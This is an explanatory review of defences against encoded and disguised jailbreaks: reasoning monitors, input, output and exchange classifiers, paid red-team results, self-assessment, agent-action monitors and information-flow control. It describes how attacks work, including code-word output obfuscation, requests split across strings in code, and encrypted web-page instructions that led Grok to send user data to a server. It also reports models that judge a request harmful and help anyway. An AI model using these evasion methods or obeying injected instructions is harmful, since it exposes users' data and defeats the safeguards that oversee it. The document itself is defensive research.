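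Short requests in familiar encodings are therefore the most likely to leave no readable trace in the model's written reasoning. A long technical task probably leaves one, as it did with Zhu and colleagues' biology agent. When the model writes no readable reasoning, a developer needs a probe on the model's activations or a classifier that compares the prompt with the answer.

### When a model recognizes harm and helps anyway

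A chain of thought may contain both a decoded request and a judgement about it, and the decoding is easier to trust. If a model cannot decode silently, its answer depends on the decoding it has written. For example, if it decoded "Texas" as "Ohio" in a question about state capitals, it would answer "Columbus". An attacker who wants a useful answer therefore needs the written decoding to be roughly right. But the model's written judgement could include a reason for complying that had little influence on what it did.

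A model may correctly judge a request to be harmful and still not refuse it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that after further training on harmless maths or programming problems, reasoning models could reason their way around their safety training, for example by assuming that the user had a good reason for a harmful request.

Yeo and colleagues found the same weakness. They gave the original models jailbreak prompts along with accurate statements of intent written by their trained models. GPT-4.1 mini then refused almost every time, but Qwen still often complied. They also fine-tuned models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. In one example, a model instructed to analyse intent described the request correctly as harmful and then helped.

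Deliberative alignment reduces this problem but does not remove it. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six smaller models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning written by seven stronger ones. The training cut the success rate of PAIR attacks from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 88% to 68% for Llama 3.2 1B.

The trained models were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, and many requests that had received an unsafe answer got safe answers more than half the time. The unsafe answers usually still came with reasoning.

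To see where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers compared each trained model with its base model, the version from before this training. They ran both on the same prompt and answer and measured the similarity of their activations at the last token:

similarity = (h_trained · h_base) / (|h_trained| × |h_base|)

Here h_trained and h_base are the two lists of activations, and their similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction. The similarity tended to be higher for unsafe answers, which suggests that the base model's behaviour persisted after the training.

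Choosing the least similar of eight answers lowered the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% on three sets of jailbreaks. After reinforcement learning, it still lowered the rate by an average of 22% to 48%. But the method requires eight answers to every prompt, and it lowered scores in mathematics and general knowledge by about 8% and 11%. The link between similarity and unsafe answers is also only a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the base model's habits caused those answers. OpenAI's much larger models may be more consistent than these small ones.

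### A separate monitor for the reasoning

If a model's reasoning leads it to comply with a harmful request, a separate monitor can still read the decoded request there and block the answer. The monitor should give more weight to the request than to the model's reasons for complying, since an attacker may have supplied those reasons. It must also finish checking before the service releases the answer. OpenAI monitors agents' chains of thought as one of several layers of defence.

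In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement on two models that accept text and images. They disguised harmful requests in eleven ways, six of which put the request in a picture. The guarded model transcribed any picture and restated the request in one or two plain sentences, without answering it. One of five external classifiers then judged the restatement.

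For requests in pictures, the researchers separated the effect of decoding from that of rewording. With the classifier WildGuard and the model Qwen2.5-VL, they found:

| What WildGuard judged | Harmful pictures blocked | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The raw transcript | 92% | 69% |
| A reworded transcript, not decoded | 42% | 46% |
| A decoded restatement | About 69% | About 48% |

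With decoding, the share of harmful pictures blocked rose by 25 to 27 percentage points for all five classifiers. But the restatement did worse than the raw transcript, probably because it left out details. It kept about 40% of the original request's content words, compared with 80% in the transcript. So a monitor should read the full chain of thought instead of a summary where possible.

The restatement also failed to stop an attacker who could choose the most effective of the eleven disguises for each request. Against Qwen2.5-VL, such an attacker succeeded on 66% of requests when the best classifier was the only defense, and on 68% when the defense was the best combination of classifier and restatement. For requests hidden in program code, restatement lowered the share that the classifiers blocked. They blocked 97% of these requests when they were written in plain language, 43% when they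 were written in code, and only 18% to 27% after the model had restated the code in prose.

Checking both the restatement and the text before decoding reduced the attacker's success to between 43% and 69%, depending on the classifier and model. However, with the better-calibrated classifiers, 83% to 91% of harmless prompts were then refused. These prompts were chosen to sound dangerous, and Qwen2.5-VL refused 26% of them even without a classifier.

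A monitor that reads a real chain of thought might do better. The models in this study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they wrote the restatement as a separate task, then answered from the original prompt. They could leave part of the request out of the restatement without making the answer worse. A model that relies on its written decoding to answer has to include the important details, so the monitor can read them too.

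## Checking the output, alone and together with the prompt

The argument for an output classifier is that a model still has to answer a request it decodes silently, even though its chain of thought may contain nothing readable. If a user asks in Base64 for the capital of Texas, a useful reply contains the word "Austin", which a checker can read without being able to decode Base64. Someone who wants dangerous instructions likewise needs the model to state them at some point.

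Checking the answer also avoids some false alarms. The student with the homework cipher gets back a sentence about the weather, which is plainly harmless, so an output classifier should let it through.

However, an answer only has to be useful to the person who asked, and that person has the prompt. Suppose a user encodes the question "Is Austin the capital of Texas?" and the model replies "Yes". The user has an answer, but a checker that receives only "Yes" cannot identify the question.

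### Answers that need the prompt as a key

Attackers can deliberately create this situation through output obfuscation. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a system with separate input and output classifiers, attackers got the model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless-sounding ones, or to answer in metaphors and riddles. In an example the researchers wrote to illustrate this, the prompt gives two ingredients poetic names, and the answer explains how to combine them without using their real names.

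A more capable output classifier would be able to read some disguised answers, such as those in Base64, without seeing the prompt. It would have more trouble with an answer about "food flavorings", because only the prompt explains that the words mean chemical reagents. Temperatures and quantities that make no sense in a kitchen might still reveal the disguise.

The input classifier was supposed to block prompts that set up such codes. Attackers got around it with reconstruction attacks, and added output obfuscation where they needed it. The output classifier then received the coded answer without the key, which the input classifier had received but failed to detect among the harmless text.

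### Can a checker judge an answer by its meaning?

Glukhov and colleagues argue that no output checker can solve this problem in general. Their theorem concerns checkers that judge answers by meaning, and it has three premises:

- A disguised answer is as harmful as the plain one if the recipient can undo the disguise.
- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes.
- The checker doesn't know which transformations the user can undo.

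Suppose a model can give only four answers, "Austin", "Boise", "Dover" and "Salem", and the developer forbids "Austin". A user who has agreed with the model to swap "Austin" and "Dover" can learn the forbidden answer by receiving "Dover". By the first premise, the checker must then block "Dover" too. But the user might have agreed to swap "Austin" with "Boise" or "Salem" instead, and the checker can't tell which swap was agreed. The only consistent policies are therefore to forbid all four answers or none.

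In general, let Σⁿ be the set of all answers up to n tokens long and P the subset the developer permits. Under the three premises, P is either empty or equal to Σⁿ.

The proof is sound, but its first premise requires a checker to block any answer that could carry a forbidden meaning for somebody, however unlikely that is. A real classifier estimates how likely harm is, and "Dover" nearly always just means the capital of Delaware.

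The proof also relies on a code that turns a forbidden answer into one particular innocent answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often don't know which answers a checker permits, so they would use a general cipher instead. Its output usually looks strange, so a checker can flag it. Models also make mistakes when they transform text, although a code interpreter can do the transformation for them.

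The third premise matters most for the design of a checker. The user has to describe the transformation to the model, normally in the prompt, so a checker that reads the prompt may find the key there. Glukhov and colleagues make a separate argument based on the fact that prompts can contain programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. They note that the theorem strictly applies only to idealized machines with unlimited memory. It is also less of an obstacle to a checker that sees both the prompt and the answer, because such a checker doesn't have to predict what the model will do with the prompt.

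Some transformations, such as public-key encryption, are easy to apply but very hard to reverse, so even a checker with both the prompt and the output would not have enough to decode the answer. The checker could still recognize that the user had asked for an encrypted answer and refuse. The plain answer would also exist before encryption, in the model's activations and perhaps in its chain of thought or a tool call.

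The theorem would not apply if a developer restricted the model to answers from an approved list. That could suit a service that handles a few standard questions, but it would make a general assistant nearly useless.

### Answers whose harm is hard to determine

Besides their theorem about prompt filters, Ball and colleagues prove a limit on output filters. It holds even if the filter reads the prompt and the answer together and runs for longer than the model. The limit applies to answers whose harm is hard to determine. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of clients.

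A function H, called a harmfulness oracle, assigns each answer a number. Zero means harmless, and higher numbers mean more harm. The number depends on what would happen in the world if someone used the answer. Neither the model nor the filter has access to H while the model is running, though both may have learned from past examples.

The theorem starts with any model M that gives harmless answers. If time-lock puzzles exist, there is another model M′, about as fast as M, and an oracle H′ that rates the answers of M′ as harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell those answers from M's. The proof reuses the method for hiding puzzles in ordinary text but puts the puzzle in the answer. The puzzle takes too long for the model or any efficient filter to solve. H′ is defined to extract the hidden message and rate the answer by what the message contains.

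This has little bearing on a user who wants forbidden instructions. No user could solve the puzzle either, so the hidden message would help nobody. It counts as harmful only because H′ is defined that way. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Weapon instructions are much closer to that case, since they must be clear enough for someone to follow.

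The theorem is more relevant to advice with distant consequences, or to a model the developer doesn't trust. Ball and colleagues infer from it that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to find out how harmful it is.

### Reading the answer beside the prompt

An exchange classifier receives both the key and the coded answer. Cunningham and colleagues built one that first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. Once the guarded model starts to write, the classifier processes the answer in small batches of tokens and scores each batch in the context of everything before it. It uses prompt caching, which stores its computation for earlier text, so it doesn't reprocess the whole prompt for every batch.

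It needed no special training. The researchers found that their ordinary input classifier, when given the answer too, was already effective.

They expected this design to help against reconstruction attacks because the model joins the pieces in its answer. Suppose a prompt hides the question about the capital of Texas in three strings among thousands of lines of code, and tells the model to restate the question in an unusual format before answering it. The three strings are easy to miss in the prompt, but they appear side by side in the answer, in a passage that looks like a cipher. Input classifiers are trained to block ciphers, but in the older design they never received the answer.

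The exchange classifier still has to connect the prompt and the output. If a model gives a fluent answer in code words without first restating the question, the classifier must find the key in the prompt and apply it. A classifier much less capable than the guarded model may fail at this, so reading both texts reduces the computational gap but does not eliminate it.

### Results from paid testers

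Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four systems in turn. Testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. A strategy worked on a question if the answer had at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions. Testers could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign.

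The four systems were:

- **Separate classifiers:** an input classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller output classifier.
- **Exchange classifier:** one classifier, also built from Claude Haiku 3.5, which read the prompt and the answer.
- **Two-stage system:** a small exchange classifier that screened all traffic and a larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, that made the decision.
- **Production system:** a probe that screened all traffic, and a decision that combined the probe's score with that of a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

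| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries from testers | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Strategies that worked on all eight questions | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
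| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

By the testers' estimates, the four strategies that worked on every question against the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such strategy against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, less than for the exchange classifier. The only high-risk vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours, but testers found a first vulnerability sooner than that in every other system. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system in total.

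Testers in the paid program found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A result of zero therefore depends partly on who does the testing and what tools they have.

### How much the counts show

Anthropic says the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half. The rates in the table support this, but they are based on very few events.

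Testers found 15 high-risk vulnerabilities in the first two systems combined, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If the two systems had been equally weak, about 3.7 of the 15 would have been expected in the exchange classifier, and testers found 2. The probability of finding 2 or fewer by chance is

P = Σ (k = 0 to 2) C(15, k) × 0.245^k × 0.755^(15−k) ≈ 0.25

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k vulnerabilities out of 15. A result this favourable would therefore occur about a quarter of the time even if reading the prompt and the answer together made no difference. The strategies that worked on all eight questions provide even less evidence. Testers found 5.8 of these per million queries against the separate classifiers and 4.4 against the exchange classifier.

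Pooling the results for all three systems that judge the whole exchange gives stronger evidence. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in these systems in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all the systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the whole-exchange systems would occur a little less than 5% of the time. Both calculations treat every query as an independent chance of success, but a single tester may send thousands of related queries, so the true uncertainty is larger.

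The systems also differed in ways unrelated to reading the prompt, most importantly in the size of the classifier that checked the answers. The exchange design used a Haiku-sized classifier, and the older design used a smaller one. Larger classifiers generally catch more attacks, so some of the improvement may come from size alone. A fairer test would have compared the exchange classifier with a Haiku-sized output classifier that didn't receive the prompt.

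The guarded models also differed, since the separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected the newer Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, because earlier tests had shown that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. The newer model could also make the system either more or less robust, because it may refuse more attacks but may also be better at following a complicated disguise.

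For the last two systems, the researchers also changed the test. They replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old questions and the criteria for scoring answers to them. This probably made the testers more effective, so the low counts for these systems are more impressive than they look. But the researchers also raised the rewards for universal strategies and lowered them for strategies that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged testers from reporting partial successes.

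Even finding no universal jailbreaks in the production system is weak evidence by itself. At the rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would produce on average about 1.1 strategies that worked on all eight questions, so the chance of finding none would be roughly one in three.

The results make it likely that systems that judge the whole exchange are more robust than separate classifiers, but they don't show how much more. The argument about keys supports exchange classifiers at least as strongly, because a checker that can't see the prompt may have no way to learn what "food flavorings" means.

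### What the cascade saves

The savings in compute are much clearer than the gains in robustness. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers because a larger model had to read every answer. The two-stage system reduced the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4.

The cascade's first classifier uses about a third as much compute as its second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If checking everything with the second classifier would take 100 units of compute, checking everything with the first takes about 33, and checking a tenth of it again with the second takes another 10. The total is about 43 units, of which the first stage uses about 77%. The cascade accounts for only part of the savings over the original exchange classifier. Even without a first stage, newer models and more efficient software cut the second classifier's compute to a third of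 the original's.

The first-stage classifier still used most of the compute, so the production system replaced it with a probe, which uses almost none. This reduced the system's compute by another factor of about 8.

When the probe passes an exchange on, the production system combines two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the guarded model answers in a cipher that the external classifier can't read. If the probe gives a score of 4 and the classifier a score of −2, the final score is 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × (−2), or 1.3. The probe's score still counts, whereas a system that left the decision entirely to the classifier would let the exchange through. Combining the scores doesn't help if the probe's own score is too low to trigger the second stage.

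Anthropic's announcement describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from its original system, which refused an additional 0.38% of traffic. The drop is only about a third when compared with the separate classifiers in the same study. The production system also refused slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the two-stage system. These rates come from different periods and different models, so small differences between them may not mean much.

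### Screening by topic

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a cascade in which a fast classifier determines whether the content is related to biology, and a second check that uses more compute then looks for harm. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a jailbreak.

Recognizing a topic is easier than recognizing an attack, so a small model can do it reliably. Screening by topic also doesn't depend on which jailbreaks the developer already knows about. But it sends biology students' ordinary questions to the second stage, which adds to that stage's work.

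The larger problem is that disguising a request can change its apparent topic. A conversation about flavorings may not look like chemistry, and a classifier that can't decode an encoded question can't identify its topic. The second check, which takes more compute, would then never run. A topic classifier could treat unreadable text as its own topic and send it to the second check, but code words in fluent text would still get through. OpenAI's newer system for GPT-5.6 Sol triggers its second check with a classifier that reads activations, which may avoid this weakness when the guarded model has decoded the request.

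### Matching the request to the answer

An exchange classifier learns from examples how prompts and answers relate. SENTINEL, the system in *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares them explicitly. It relies on the observation that an answer usually resembles the part of the prompt that expresses what the user really wants.

Suppose a user hides the question about the capital of Texas in a long story, and the model starts its answer with "The capital of Texas is". The hidden question has something in common with the answer, while most of the story does not. A program that looks for the part of the prompt closest to the answer can therefore pick out the question and discard the story.

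SENTINEL divides the prompt and the unfinished answer into short overlapping passages. It represents each passage by the average of the guarded model's final-layer activations for its tokens, and calculates the distances between passages. It then chooses weights that minimize

pᵀD_xy q − α(pᵀD_xx p + qᵀD_yy q)

Here p holds the weights for passages in the prompt and q the weights for passages in the answer, and each set sums to 1. D_xy contains the distances between prompt passages and answer passages. The first term is small when the weight falls on prompt and answer passages that resemble each other.

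D_xx and D_yy contain the distances within the prompt and within the answer. The terms in brackets reward the system for choosing varied passages, since it could otherwise put all the weight on a single matching pair and leave out the rest of the request. The number α controls the balance.

The system shortens the exchange to the tokens with the highest weights, using several cut-offs to produce different versions. It runs these through the guarded model and measures how far the activations point in a direction associated with refusals. If the average is too high, the system stops the answer. It repeats this check at regular intervals while the model writes, up to a fixed number of times.

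On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, SENTINEL reduced the attack success rate to below 5% for Mistral 7B and to about 3% for Llama 3 8B. The attacks included one that spreads a request through a puzzle and another that mixes harmful and harmless aims. Chen and colleagues report that SENTINEL also withstood attacks designed to mislead its matching step.

These are small open models, and the threshold would affect too many harmless prompts for a large service. It is two standard deviations above the average score for harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues expect this to leave about 97.5% of them unaffected, but the other 2.5% would be 25,000 in every million.

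The main assumption may also fail when a request uses code words. If both the prompt and the answer refer to "the kitchen of the ranch", the matching passages will be about the kitchen, and the shortened version may leave out the key that connects them to Texas. The method seems better suited to requests buried in distracting text than to requests written in code words.

### Asking the guarded model afterwards

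A developer can also have the guarded model judge the exchange after answering. This removes the difference in ability between model and checker, because the same model does both jobs. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each response, software adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. The model then writes a brief assessment of whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether the model refused.

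The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens. With Claude Fable 5, the assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic has used it since June 2026 and has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

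The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't count harm that both classifiers missed. Because the assessment comes after the answer, it can help find misuse and improve other checks, but it can't stop a particular reply. A false-positive rate of 1% would also be far too high for blocking.

The attacker's prompt may also still be in the conversation when the model assesses its own answer. Instructions that led the model to help might then lead it to judge that help harmless. An external classifier that reads the same prompt could be misled too, but it is less likely to fail in exactly the same way.

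### Classifiers in use in 2026

Anthropic's study measured these rates on an earlier and narrower task than its current classifiers perform. The production system in that study guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about weapons. Anthropic's 2026 models are much more capable, and their safeguards also cover cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask the same questions.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries on some topics in place of Fable 5. This makes a false alarm less annoying, because an honest user still gets help. Anthropic set the safeguards conservatively, knowing they would sometimes catch harmless requests. At launch in June, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic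 in the earlier study.

Anthropic then tightened some safeguards and loosened others. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the models in over 99% of cases. A high rate against one known technique is weak evidence that the classifier would block a new one. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

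A classifier can catch harmful exchanges only while it is switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, so a harmful request in those exchanges would have needed no disguise to get past them. Cunningham and colleagues had similarly found in their own tests that software faults sometimes worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system from end to end.

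Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, shows that the trade-off remains unresolved. Because the model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, the company kept a wider safety margin and expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests. These classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

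Anthropic also varies the safeguards by user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Verifying users in this way gives a developer information that neither the prompt nor the answer contains.

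At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI development. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches, so the quality of the classifiers now helps determine when Anthropic releases a model.

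## Checking what an agent does

A text-only chatbot can do harm only through its answer. An agent can also send an email, make a payment or open a web page, and it may do so long before it writes anything to the user. Developers can add a check on these actions too.

An instruction can reach an agent in a form that no filter can read, but the agent must put it into a readable form to carry it out. An email needs an address, and a payment needs an account and an amount. Costa, Köpf and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that a tool call has a fixed structure that software can parse, and that the application decides whether to execute it.

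Suppose a web page contains the Base64 form of "Email the capital of Texas to Ana". If an agent follows this instruction, its tool call has to name the mail tool and give Ana's address in a form the mail software can read. The body of the email probably contains the word "Austin", but it could be written in cipher and the software would still deliver it.

The instruction in this example comes from whoever wrote the web page, and the user may not know about it. This is a prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that once a model has credentials or can act, an injection can leak data or change records without permission.

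### Encrypted instructions on a web page

In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI published two examples in which the instructions were encrypted. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes how the company's researchers asked xAI's assistant, Grok, to summarize a web page they had prepared. They also typed an encrypted request directly into Google's Gemini. Both assistants could run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment.

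| | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instructions | A web page | The user's own prompt |
| What an input check had in front of it | Encrypted text | Encrypted text |
| Where the text became readable | In the output of the code sandbox | In the output of the code sandbox |
| Where the harm occurred | In a web request that sent the user's personal details and prompts to the researchers' server | In the answer, which contained material that Gemini normally refuses to write |

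A more capable input classifier would not have solved this problem, because it would have had to run a program to undo the encryption.

A check on Grok's actions would have had more evidence than an input filter. Grok had read an outside page and run code, and was about to send the user's data to an unfamiliar server. A developer could treat that sequence as suspicious without decrypting anything. Adversa AI recommends alerts for such sequences. It also recommends showing the user exactly what the agent will send and asking for approval before the agent sends it to a new destination. It advises against blocking all encrypted text that comes with decryption instructions, and recommends only flagging it for review.

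Adversa AI reported the Grok attack to xAI on June 3. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it did not reply to further messages on August 4 and 10. The attack still worked on August 19. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) explains that Adversa AI did not report the Gemini attack to Google because Google's disclosure program excludes jailbreaks. The Gemini attack had become much less successful since June, but the researchers could not tell whether new filters or new models were responsible.

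The demonstrations show that these attacks were possible. Adversa AI gives no success rates and sells software that it says can stop such attacks, so its account is weaker evidence of how common or serious the problem is.

### Judging the action or the content

A monitor for agents can judge whether a conversation contains something harmful, or whether the agent itself is doing something harmful. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared these approaches in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They assembled about 6,200 traces, each a record of the messages between a user, an agent and its tools during one job.

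In some harmful traces, a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests within one conversation. In the others, an injected instruction arrives in a tool result, such as an email. The injection traces begin with recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Google's Gemma 4 model generated the tools' results and the rest of the agent's messages, so no real tool ran.

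The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Most were language models told to rate suspicion from 1 to 10, and three used ready-made safety classifiers. The table shows the AUROC of four configurations that used Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor received | What it judged | Split tasks | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
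| The whole conversation so far | The intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Quotations that another step had picked out as suspicious | The agent's behaviour | 0.953 | 0.990 |

Judging content worked as well as judging actions on split tasks, but was little better than chance on injected instructions. This is because the harmless traces used for comparison also contain injected instructions, which the agent ignores as it finishes the user's job. A monitor that judges content therefore finds the same alarming instruction in both harmful and harmless traces, even though the agent's actions differ.

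Whether it is a mistake to flag an injection that the agent ignored depends on what the flag is for. A company may want to know that someone has planted instructions in its users' email. But if the flag stops the job, the user loses work even though the agent behaved correctly.

All the injected instructions were in plain text, so the benchmark doesn't directly test encrypted ones. The first row is still encouraging, because the monitor in that row never received the injected instruction, and encrypting it would have hidden nothing from the monitor. However, the agents in these traces usually announce their next action, often naming the recipient or account. A real agent might act without announcing it, which would leave the monitor with only the tool call.

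A monitor also needs some ability to judge actions. With Qwen3.5 models as the monitor, AUROC on injected instructions fell from 0.984 for the 27-billion-parameter model to 0.814 for the 2-billion-parameter model. Rereading the whole conversation after every message takes more computation. Over a conversation of N equally long messages, the monitor reads N(N + 1)/2 messages in total, or 2,628 for 72 messages. Prompt caching would avoid much of this work.

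### Raising the alarm at the right time

A high AUROC doesn't show that a monitor flags harm in time to prevent it. An agent can't get stolen data back, so a flag after the theft is too late. Flagging every long job at its first message would be early enough but would make agents useless.

Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window. Let E be the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful, and X the tool call that carries out the overall harmful goal. The window is

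W = [E, X]

If t* is the position of the monitor's first flag, the aim is to maximize

P(t* is in W | the trace is harmful)

while flagging no more than 10% of harmless traces.

One of their traces has 72 messages, numbered from 0 to 71. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects passwords from the replies and logs in to a company's system. At message 67 it says it will email financial data to the attacker, and at message 68 it does. The harm window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a first flag at message 14 counts as early and one at message 71 counts as late.

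On split tasks, the monitors that judged actions first flagged only 33% to 50% of harmful traces inside the window. Nearly all their other first flags on harmful traces came too early. These percentages make the monitors look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same harmless traces on which they measured false alarms. When they set the threshold on separate traces, as a developer would have to, the monitor that judged the latest action flagged 21% of harmful traces inside the window, 74% too early and less than 1% late, and missed 4%.

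Much of this comes from how the benchmark defines the start of harm. In 18 of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, the agent was preparing to do harm, such as by drafting a phishing email or searching for someone's login details. In two more, the agent had already begun to do harm, and the benchmark's label marked the start too late. Only one flag was plainly mistaken.

A developer who wants to prevent phishing would probably welcome a warning at message 14. But a company might draft the same phishing email for staff training, so the warning justifies a closer look more than it justifies stopping the job. The timing score is therefore more useful for measuring how well a monitor can identify the action that justifies a block than for measuring how much harm the monitor would prevent, which it measures poorly.

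Timing was much better for injected instructions. The monitor that judged the latest action put its first flag in the window 95% of the time, even though the window was usually only two messages long. After an injected instruction, the agent typically goes straight to an unrelated action, without long preparation that could trigger an early flag.

The monitors also flagged many traces in which the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues copied the split-task traces and changed the copies so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. For most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies because of the agent's earlier preparation. The monitor that judged the tasks' intent usually flagged over 80%. It often gave the refusal itself a high suspicion score, apparently because the refusal mentioned the harm the agent was declining to do.

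The larger obstacle to using these monitors is the false-positive rate. Stopping 10% of harmless jobs would interrupt 100,000 of every million. With Gemma 4, five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat had a false-positive rate above 2% at every threshold that flagged anything. These monitors could send cases to a second check, but they aren't ready to stop agents on their own. The benchmark also didn't include attackers who adapt to the monitor.

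### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer can instead prevent some actions by design, most simply by limiting the agent's permissions. An agent that summarizes web pages doesn't need to make payments, so the developer can leave out the payment tool. More detailed rules can restrict the arguments of a tool call, for example by allowing email only to addresses inside the company.

Data-flow limits also depend on where information came from. In FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, software attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as models and tools process it. One label records whether the data is trustworthy, and another records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label.

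For example, suppose Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another. A summary of both may go only to people who have permission to read each of them:

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Carla} = {Ben}

If the agent tries to send the summary to Carla, a fixed rule blocks the email, so no model has to judge whether it looks suspicious.

The trustworthiness label works similarly. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to a manager, but one email contains an instruction to send private messages to a stranger. Once the agent reads that email, everything it has read counts as untrusted, and the rules forbid it from taking an important action based on any of it.

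That would stop the attack, but it could also stop the agent from emailing the manager. FIDES avoids this by keeping the text of the emails in a variable. The model that plans the actions receives only the variable's name, so it can have a summary sent to the manager without reading the hostile instruction. If it needs a fact from the text, a second model with no access to tools extracts the fact in a fixed format, which makes it hard for an instruction to get through.

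This works best for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, in which the same sequence of actions is right whatever the data contains. Sending a summary to the manager is an example. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do list" is not data-independent, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do. The more an agent must act on text from outsiders, the less a developer can restrict the influence of that text.

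With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With rules enforced, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the rules switched off, hiding text in variables reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%. Injections also succeeded against FIDES when the rules were off, so the protection came from the rules.

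This approach suits encrypted instructions well because the rules should apply without anyone reading the text first, provided that text from a web page keeps its untrusted label when a program decrypts it. The published tests do not include the attack on Grok, but a rule against sending private data to an outside address when an untrusted page prompts it would apply to the step that did the harm.

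How many tasks an agent can still complete depends on the rules it must follow. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested another system, ELBA, on AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.7, under a severe condition in which part of the agent always followed the injected instruction. Enforcing ELBA's policies raised the number of injections resisted from 425 to 735, but it cut the number of tasks completed under attack by about a third, from 523 to 351, because the policies also blocked legitimate actions.

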